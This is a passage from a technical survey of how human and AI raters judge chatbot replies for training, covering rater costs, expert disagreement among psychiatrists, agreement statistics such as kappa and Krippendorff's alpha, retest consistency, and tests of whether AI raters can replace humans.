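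Wages give a rough idea of the cost of raters. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes journalists who rate chatbot replies through Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. One earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects and another about $35. If a verdict on the financial rule takes two minutes, a rater on $20 an hour costs about 67 cents per verdict, and a financial planner who charges $200 an hour costs ten times as much. Discarded work adds to the cost. According to Lambert, buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones, because the first weeks are spent on calibration.

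The planner may not be worth the extra money here. A planner can judge whether "most people your age do best with a cheap index fund" is good advice, but the rule forbids good advice as well as bad. The rater has to decide whether the sentence recommends something, which mainly takes careful reading. A planner would be more useful for writing the training examples or for spotting a recommendation hidden in technical language.

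### Whether expertise brings agreement

Developers often hire experts because they expect experts to agree with one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls expert annotation "non-negotiable" for safety-critical evaluation. It rates experts' consistency as high and crowd workers' as variable.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts agreed with each other on 49.9% of the comparisons. Jha gives no matching figure for the crowd workers, but the published counts imply that they agreed with each other on about 55% of the comparisons on which the experts agreed. Those were probably the easier ones, so the crowd workers' overall agreement rate is likely to be somewhat lower, which would put it fairly close to the experts' rate.

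The choice of rater pool affected the answers. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. However, these were judgments of overall preference, on which people can reasonably differ.

An expert and a crowd agreed much more on a question closer to a norm. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers recruited online labelled TikTok content for hate speech, and a domain expert then relabelled 120 of the items without seeing their answers. The expert matched the crowd majority on 88.3% of these items, and on 96.3% of those on which the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with one another (average kappa 0.65 against 0.47). With only one expert, the study can't show whether experts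 agree among themselves, but for this norm the crowd majority was a reasonable and much cheaper substitute.

Training raters to a uniform standard does not guarantee that their labels are correct. *REALM* (2026) describes the people who labelled GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions in text, as trained raters of uniform quality. Yet *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites an estimate that up to 30% of the GoEmotions labels are wrong.

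### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested agreement among experts on mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental-health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four chatbots (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, giving 360 answers.

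Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. They had first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together and practising on other examples. They didn't know which chatbot had written which answer.

The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. The pooled figure for a single rater was 0.27, so 73% of the variation came from differences between the raters and from error. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the figure to 0.53, which counts as fair. For a single rater, the eight factors were all poor, ranging from 0.09 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.30 for active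 listening.

Random error can't explain the scores on boundaries. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. Rater A gave a 4 to 170 answers, and Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of those.

The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points where an answer risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The paper's table shows marginally more disagreement over answers that might reinforce hallucinations than over suicide, although the abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the subjects with the most disagreement. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

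Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly passed answers that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer could drive people away. Rater C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three applied different but defensible clinical frameworks. On this view, averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds, and more calibration wouldn't help.

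### How much three raters can show

The study shows that certification, a shared rubric and a calibration session don't guarantee agreement. One counterexample is enough to show this, and the researchers call their result an existence proof. But three raters are too few to establish their explanation for the disagreement. Each framework had only one rater, so Rater C's scores could reflect a culturally informed approach to psychiatry or Rater C's individual habits. All three trained in the United States. Each scored every answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves. The researchers interviewed them after the scoring, and people can give a coherent account of habits they never thought about at the time.

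On the two harm factors, a 5 in the published rubric means that the answer is harmless, but the paper's text treats high scores as signs of greater harm. It therefore describes Rater C, who gave the highest scores on both, as the one who saw the most danger. If Rater C followed the rubric as printed, Rater C saw the least danger, and the scores do not show one consistently strict rater.

Part of the dispute over boundaries also looks like a drafting problem. Under the rubric, a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A 2 means there is no disclaimer and the chatbot oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that sends the user to a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater A thought a referral was enough, and Rater C didn't. As the researchers say, whether a chatbot must announce that it is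 an AI is a question of values, but a developer can answer it in one sentence of the instructions without the psychiatrists first agreeing on a philosophy of care.

No crowd workers scored these answers, so the study can't show that experts agree less than other people. Low agreement isn't unusual in psychiatry. In field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual, clinicians saw patients in person, yet kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

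### Training and checking the raters

Much of the standard advice on supervising raters comes from custom and has little evidence behind it, though there is often a good reason for it. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and rated the quality management in 30% of them as subpar. Few of the papers mentioned training the raters or running a pilot study. The researchers also note that hardly anyone has measured how the recommended practices affect quality.

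In the tutorial, raters need to see the exceptions and borderline cases as well as the rule. For the financial rule, they would learn more from the credit-card calculation and the story about the aunt than from ten obvious share tips. The psychiatrists' 90-minute session shows that a tutorial may not be enough, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the session helped.

**Qualification test.** *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, required its 15 candidates to score more than 70% on an exam before starting work. Such thresholds are conventional, but they can be nearly useless when one answer is much more common than the other. Only 16% of Sparrow's ratings for the financial rule were violations. On a test with the same mix, a candidate who always answers "not broken" without reading the replies scores 84%. The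 test should therefore contain about as many violations as permitted replies, or score the two separately.

**Items with known answers.** Developers also mix items they have already labelled into the raters' work. The MultiProSE team added 100 such items to each round and discarded work that scored below 70%. In *Beat the AI* (2020), where workers wrote reading-comprehension questions, the researchers checked every batch. They disqualified anyone who fell below 80% and discarded all of that person's previous work.

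These checks measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key, which for MultiProSE was one of the paper's authors. That is fine when raters are meant to extend the developer's judgment, as long as the key is right. If the key wrongly marks an explanation of index funds as financial advice, the check will remove the raters who remembered the exception for such explanations and keep those who forgot it.

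Preference ratings have no correct answers to check them against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that existing quality checks are hard to apply to preference data, partly because it is unclear how the quality of the ratings relates to the trained model's performance.

Dismissing raters can also change the standard itself. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If those raters had only added random noise, far fewer verdicts should have changed. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, so a developer should check which ones change before deciding to remove the raters.

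**Feedback.** Klie and colleagues recommend having raters label in small batches. Someone checks each batch, and the developer clarifies the instructions or retrains the raters before the next one. This catches a misreading before it spreads through the dataset. But raters can discuss their judgments too much. Jafari and colleagues worried that longer calibration would make their psychiatrists conform to one another. This concern is serious if the raters are supplying evidence, but much less so if they are applying the developer's rule.

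Payment per item rewards speed, and a rater in a hurry may look for the word "invest" instead of reading the reply. Outlier pays by the hour, which removes that incentive, but the work is irregular. One journalist told Nieman Lab that projects dried up in the summer and he had to find another part-time job. Workers have also accused the company of not paying for hours they had logged. High turnover would waste whatever training the raters have had. Little is known about how much pay or pace affects the accuracy of verdicts on norms.

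A rater who has to answer yes or no will guess on hard cases, and those guesses look the same in the data as considered judgments. Sparrow's scale included an "unsure" option. The case for this option rests more on common sense than on experiments, but "unsure" answers are useful even if the developer leaves them out of training. If several raters are unsure about the same reply, the rule probably needs more detail, while a rater who is unsure about everything probably needs more training.

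**Protection from distressing material.** One Outlier worker told Nieman Lab that explicit or sensitive chats came up quite often, and that workers were told to flag them rather than rate them. In January 2025, workers filed several lawsuits against Scale AI, alleging that the work had harmed them psychologically and that the company had failed to provide proper support or safeguards. Employers owe their workers protection whether or not it improves the data, though distress may also affect raters' judgment. But if nobody else rates the flagged chats, the developer gets no ratings on some of the conversations where its norms matter most. A smaller group of volunteers with shorter shifts and access to counselling could rate them.

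### Contractors who use AI to do the rating

Supervision can fail even when the instructions are good. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid contractors to use AI for the work, but one said that people use it "all the time" and that the companies regularly dismiss people for it. Another admitted using AI and showed a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

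Some contractors review other contractors' work, partly to catch AI use. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection tools such as GPTZero, which are deemed unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of a single clue. Signs include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell a suspected rater what raised suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide, but this means an honest rater who writes like a chatbot never learns what to change. The reviewers' error rate is not reported.

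Secret AI use matters because it makes the ratings less independent. If three contractors paste the same reply into the same chatbot, their ratings will show high agreement, but the developer will have collected one machine opinion three times instead of three human opinions.

Known-answer items should fairly quickly catch someone like Cox's fourth source, who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. These accounts all come from a few anonymous workers willing to talk to a reporter, so they show that misconduct happens but not how common it is.

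### AI raters

Developers can also use AI openly, an approach that Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) made well known. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. In the second, an AI rater judged which of two replies better fitted a given principle. These judgments replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, while people still compared replies for helpfulness. The researchers then trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

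This moved much of the human work from judging replies to writing principles. It also made ratings far cheaper, and Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF now skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. But AI raters can still interpret a specification differently, and a single rater that misinterprets a rule will probably repeat the same error thousands of times.

Small changes in presentation can also affect AI raters. Jha had three open-weight models compare pairs of replies from MultiPref, then swapped the order of the replies. The models reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of the pairs. All three also agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Anyone reporting that an AI rater agrees with humans therefore needs to specify which group of humans they mean.

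### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether an AI rater can replace human ones. At least three people and the AI rater judge the same items, usually 50 to 100. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the AI rater agrees better with the remaining people.

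Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge 100 replies against the financial rule. With Ana left out, the AI rater matches Ben and Chloe better than Ana does on 20 replies, Ana matches them better on 15, and the other 65 are ties. Ties count for both sides, so the AI rater does at least as well as Ana on 85% of replies, and Ana does at least as well as the AI rater on 80%. The AI rater beats Ana if

$$\rho_{\text{AI}} > \rho_{\text{Ana}} - \varepsilon$$

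by more than chance would explain. Here ρ stands for those two percentages, and ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the AI rater. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. With an allowance of 0.1, the AI rater has to beat 70%, and its 85% is a clear win. Without the allowance, a lead of five points on 100 replies could easily be luck. The developer repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe and corrects for having run several tests. The AI rater passes if it beats at least half of the people.

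The allowance, ε, lets an AI rater fall further behind experts than behind crowd workers and still pass, because experts cost more. That may be a sensible trade-off in research, but it is harder to defend for a safety rule. A developer could set ε to zero in that case.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results varied widely between questions about the same material. When models judged emotional support for queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity, but on four of the other nine qualities, none did. A developer should therefore test an AI rater on each rule separately, since its success in judging insults is little evidence of how well it will judge financial advice.

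A follow-up paper, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removed the requirement that the same people judge every item, which large projects rarely meet. It tested 18 models, including versions of Gemini and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on one of the hate-speech datasets.

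A model that passes against the whole pool of raters can still fail in a particular group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues required them to pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one did. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Such failures matter most where the affected public has some authority over the norm.

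Neither test can show that the humans were right, because both use human answers as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed set of answers, the ideal AI rater always gives the majority's answer. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all mark explanations of index funds as financial advice, an AI rater that makes the same mistake gets a perfect score, while one that applies the exception correctly scores lower than all three on those replies.

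When people are mostly right, passing is good evidence of accuracy. Omar and colleagues had one dataset with independently known answers, a set of photographs that people labelled correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. For a disputed norm, however, the developer doesn't know whether the people are right.

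Passing the test is also meaningless when the human raters agree very little. In simulations, an AI rater that answered at random began to pass once Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when alpha is below 0.2. The three psychiatrists' pooled alpha was 0.15, below that cutoff.

Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that suits a written rule better. One trusted expert labels a small set of items, and the test compares how well the AI rater and ordinary raters match that expert's labels. For the financial rule, the expert could be the person at the company who wrote it and can say what the exception was meant to cover.

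## Measuring whether raters agree with each other and with themselves

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Whether 80% agreement is good depends on how often the raters would have matched by chance. For a rule that a chatbot rarely breaks, they would match by chance most of the time.

### When violations are rare

Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same 100 transcripts against the financial rule.

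| | Ben: broken | Ben: not broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: broken** | 4 | 4 |
| **Ana: not broken** | 4 | 88 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 transcripts, so raw agreement is 92%. But each rater flags only 8. If each flagged 8% of transcripts at random, they would both flag a given transcript 0.64% of the time (0.08 × 0.08) and both clear it 84.64% of the time (0.92 × 0.92), so they would still agree about 85.3% of the time.

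Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the part of the distance between chance and perfect agreement that the raters actually covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.920 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.46$$

Most of the 92% agreement comes from transcripts that neither rater flagged as suspicious. The raters agreed on only 4 of the 12 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

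Very different pairs of raters could have produced this table. Perhaps 16 of the transcripts contain financial advice, and each rater independently notices only half of them. They then both flag 4, each flags another 4 alone, and both miss the remaining 4, which still count toward raw agreement. Or perhaps only 5 transcripts contain advice, and each rater catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. These raters are much better at the job, but their counts would be almost the same.

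Kappa is about 0.46 in both cases. For the good raters, it is low partly because violations are rare, so a handful of false alarms makes up a large part of what they flag. If these raters judged a batch in which half the transcripts broke the rule, and made mistakes at the same rates, their raw agreement would drop to 87% but their kappa would rise to 0.74. A developer should therefore look at all four counts as well as kappa, and needs some transcripts with known answers to find out which kind of raters it has.

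*PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user's preferences. On one question, its two raters agreed 97.75% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. On another, one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of exactly 0. With so few rejections, neither the agreement rate nor kappa can show whether the raters were excellent or approved items without much thought.

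### Which statistic fits which data

| Statistic | Suitable data |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who judged the same items and sorted them into categories, such as broken and not broken |
| Weighted kappa | The same, but with ordered answers, so that a near miss counts less than a wide one |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, with the same number of ratings for every item but not necessarily from the same people |
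| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps in the data, using categories, ordered answers or numbers |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. The developer chooses how to measure disagreement. For rule verdicts, any mismatch counts fully, while on a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of three points counts more than a gap of one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot replies, uses the version for ordered scales because only three of the eight raters rated each pair.

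The coefficients also correct for chance differently. Cohen's kappa calculates expected agreement from how often each rater uses each label, while alpha and Fleiss' kappa pool everyone's ratings. If Ana flags 5% of transcripts and Ben flags 20%, Cohen's kappa comes out slightly higher because it partly corrects for their difference in strictness. There is no reason to correct for that difference when all raters are supposed to apply the same threshold.

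The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in ratings that is due to real differences between items. One version counts it as disagreement when a rater is always a point stricter than the others, and another does not. The first version is the right one if the developer will apply a pass mark. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation falls when the items are all alike, because there is then little real variation to detect.

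Averaging several raters makes scores more reliable. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Under this formula, averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would require eleven psychiatrists. The formula assumes that the differences between raters are random.

### Published agreement rates

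In the early RLHF projects, people agreed on roughly two thirds to three quarters of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a second group who had produced none of it agreed 77% of the time. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers for the company's 2022 helpful-and-harmless data.

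Two raters choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and a rate of 63% to 0.26. By this measure, 73% agreement on such comparisons is about as good as Ana and Ben's 92% on the financial rule.

Recent figures are mostly similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a test of automatic judges for AI agents, three people were unanimous on only 51% of 150 pairs, and alpha was 0.35. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reports human agreement of almost 80%.

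Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's data, with two students labeling each item. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.43 when students compared two replies and 0.48 when they scored each reply separately. This does not support the common view that people compare more reliably than they score, which Christiano's team also held for video clips. However, the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the result might differ for a specific norm.

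These figures can't be used to rank one group of raters above another, because they depend heavily on what raters are asked and how agreement is calculated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the same eight people rated the same 90 pairs of replies for similarity of form and of meaning. Alpha was 0.61 for form and 0.33 for meaning. The way ties are counted also matters. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters could answer that they had no preference, and they gave identical answers 59% of the time. Agreement rises to 81% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with any answer.

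Filtering has the largest effect on measured agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.49 for the ratings they collected. Keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, raised kappa to 0.84. Dropping the pairs with no overall preference then raised it to 0.88, and both increases came without any rater changing an answer. Such filtering may be sensible for training on clear preferences, but a developer who does the same with rule verdicts throws away the replies that show where the rule is unclear.

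A model that learns the majority view can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose 80 out of 100 experts would choose reply A. Two experts picked at random agree 68% of the time, but a model that always chooses A matches a random expert 80% of the time. People therefore misread agreement when they treat it as a limit on how well a model can do. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, for example, treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels.

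### Asking the same person twice

Raters who contradict themselves can't agree reliably with anyone else. If a rater gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, they will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time. Two such raters will also match only 82% of the time, even if they share every usual answer. A developer who measures only agreement between raters can't tell whether mismatches come from this inconsistency or from real differences in how raters interpret the rule.

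Retests directly measure whether raters agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare chatbot replies to their own past questions, then repeat the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample was small, and a change to "about the same" counted as a disagreement, just as a full reversal did. But the raters were judging replies to their own questions, so nobody was better placed to say which reply they preferred.

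People have been more consistent when making moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices twice in every session. They shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the details to make it harder for people to answer from memory. Among the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, answers changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

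*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same research group, helps to explain why. People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, but only 86% to 88% when opinion was divided. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in less than 2% of cases. General carelessness or misclicks should have affected the easy choices too, but hard choices demand more attention, so inattention may still explain part of the difference.

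Comparing how well raters agree with themselves and with each other shows where disagreement comes from. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters saw three pairs again later in the session. They repeated their exact score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question, and never moved by more than one point. Different raters were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time. Individual raters were therefore fairly consistent, and much of the disagreement came from differing ideas of similarity.

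Dsouza and Kovatchev used the scores each student gave to two replies separately to infer which one the student preferred, then checked this against the student's direct comparison of the same two replies. The preferences matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than those of two different students. Few of the replies that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other, so much of the disagreement came from the format.

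Wu tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected reply labeled as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an account of why Lucifer is linked to the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

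When raters don't notice a swap, written explanations become weaker evidence that a rater had a settled reason. But raters may miss a swap because the page shows only one reply and people seldom expect a survey to deceive them, so missing it doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary.

### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that developers should ask whether an answer reflects any preference before deciding how to combine it with other answers. They searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated similar items. One, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), was built to record how values differ between people and contains 1,500 participants' scores for chatbot replies in their own conversations. For the other, *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people each rate how harmful 150 user prompts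 were, from 0 to 100.

The same person's two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example | Cases |
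|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | The task required an answer, so the rater gave one | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | Whichever consideration came to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement fault | A misreading of the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
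| Genuine preference | A real view, though not yet a settled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The categories need different treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues would use genuine preferences for training and exclude or give less weight to answers that don't reflect an opinion. When people form opinions on the spot, the developer should improve the question. When the measurement is faulty, the developer should fix the task or screen the raters.

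PluriHarms tested whether wording affected ratings, using three pairs of differently worded requests that it treated as equivalent. In 16.7% of the paired ratings, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

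### How well the evidence holds up

The headline counts overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies, and the different replies in the other pairs may have deserved different scores. The rate also depends on how one collects the pairs. In a much larger pool in the appendix, with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) count as inconsistent. The 44 strict cases don't give a better rate, because the paper doesn't report how many identical items people scored consistently. PRISM also showed two replies from the same model in later turns, so some of the identical replies may have appeared on screen together instead of days apart.

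The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs differed in ways that the researchers thought should affect the score. By my arithmetic from their tables, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score. Li and colleagues built their collection by asking an AI model to rewrite each prompt at eleven levels of harm, so similar prompts may well differ in substance. Raters gave the two reactor prompts average scores of 80 and 65, which suggests that many saw a real difference between them, although a single researcher had decided that there was none.

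The sorting into categories is partly circular. The researchers looked for cases with no real opinion among content they thought nobody could have an opinion about. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up in the no-opinion category, and the researchers present this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

The claim that 18.6% of majority harm labels flipped without the least consistent raters is probably overstated too. In the appendix's simulation with panels of five raters, 17 of the 150 labels flipped when panels came from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two, which total 28 labels, or 18.7%. Keeping only the more consistent raters changed about 11% of labels. Some close verdicts would flip with any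 random half of the raters, but the paper doesn't report how many.

The researchers' measure of consistency is another problem. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of that rater's scores. They counted a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the researchers concluded that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient.

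Dividing by a rater's own overall variance means that someone who gives everything the top score doesn't automatically look consistent, since the ratio is undefined when scores don't vary. But a person who gives 100 to every prompt about self-harm and low scores only to harmless prompts on other themes has a ratio of zero for self-harm. A second person, who scores a question about the risks of self-injury differently from a request for instructions, gets a higher ratio and looks less reliable, although their judgments are more careful. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so the formula may explain at least part of the link between consistency and high harm scores.

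Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the contradictions, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and because they vary with wording and type of content. The kidney studies support this argument better than PRISM does, because a greeting scored 10 and then 100 is what one would expect from a distracted person moving a slider.

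The researchers argue that errors with a common direction don't average out, and that even a richer statistical model can't recover an opinion the rater never had. Both points are sound in principle, but the evidence for a common direction depends on the doubtful ratio. The researchers concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

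Their data is also about how much people liked a reply or how harmful they found a prompt. A rater applying the financial rule only has to interpret the rule, not form an opinion about investing. Such interpretations may well be more stable than ratings of liking or harm, and a developer can test this inexpensively.

### A minimal protocol

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a later session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. On a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Rewording some items and swapping the order of others makes the test more informative.

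| Check | Example for the financial rule | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | The same reply a few days later | Guessing, inattention or an unsettled reading of the rule |
| Reworded item | "I'd put it all into gold" and "Gold is where I'd put all of it" | Judging by surface wording |
| Swapped order | The same two replies with left and right exchanged | Favouring a position on the screen |

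A reworded question tests a rater's consistency only if it means the same as the original. Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" adds a second standard, so a rater could answer the two differently without being inconsistent. A colleague who hasn't seen the pair before can check that both versions mean the same thing.

The developer should also repeat some comparisons in their original order. If every repeat is swapped, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a changed answer could come from the new order or from the passage of time. Without any swaps, a preference for one side is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether position had influenced the raters or the second replies were better.

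Repeats chosen at random will mostly be replies that nobody would flag. If 16% of replies break the rule, as in Sparrow's financial ratings, 20 repeats will include about three violations. Drawing half the repeats from replies that someone has flagged is better. Twenty repeats are also too few to justify dismissing a rater. A rater who gives the same answer 90% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of matching on 16 or fewer of the 20. Combined across all raters, though, the repeats show whether the question itself produces stable answers.

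A rater who marks every reply "not broken" passes all of these checks, and only items with known answers will catch this. The checks also miss a rater who consistently misreads the rule. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such misreadings by interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. Wu's participants readily explained choices they had never made, so the interviewer should ask raters to judge new borderline replies aloud instead of justifying old verdicts.

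## Finding systematic bias in the ratings

Measuring how often raters agree cannot reveal a bias they all share, such as a tendency to trust replies that sound confident. To find a shared bias, a developer has to compare the ratings with something else, such as another person's careful check or ratings of the same reply with one feature changed.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared the factual errors that crowd workers reported in authoritative and cautious replies with the errors they found themselves. They had five language models write 1,500 replies, using hidden instructions to make some authoritative and others cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers, who were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the crowd reported factual errors in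 2.2% of the authoritative replies and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the researchers found them in 24.6% and 12.5%. The crowd therefore missed most of the errors and judged the authoritative replies to be more accurate than the cautious ones, when they were less accurate.

The researchers checked only about 60 replies in each style, so the difference is roughly 14 errors against 6 and could partly be due to chance. They were probably also stricter than the crowd, but strictness alone doesn't explain why the crowd fell 22 percentage points short on confident replies and only 5 points short on cautious ones.

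Workers of this kind were not generally careless either. In an earlier round, when similar workers saw a reply that belonged to a different prompt, they scored it lower more than 97% of the time. Their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which would reassure most developers.

### How training magnifies a small lean

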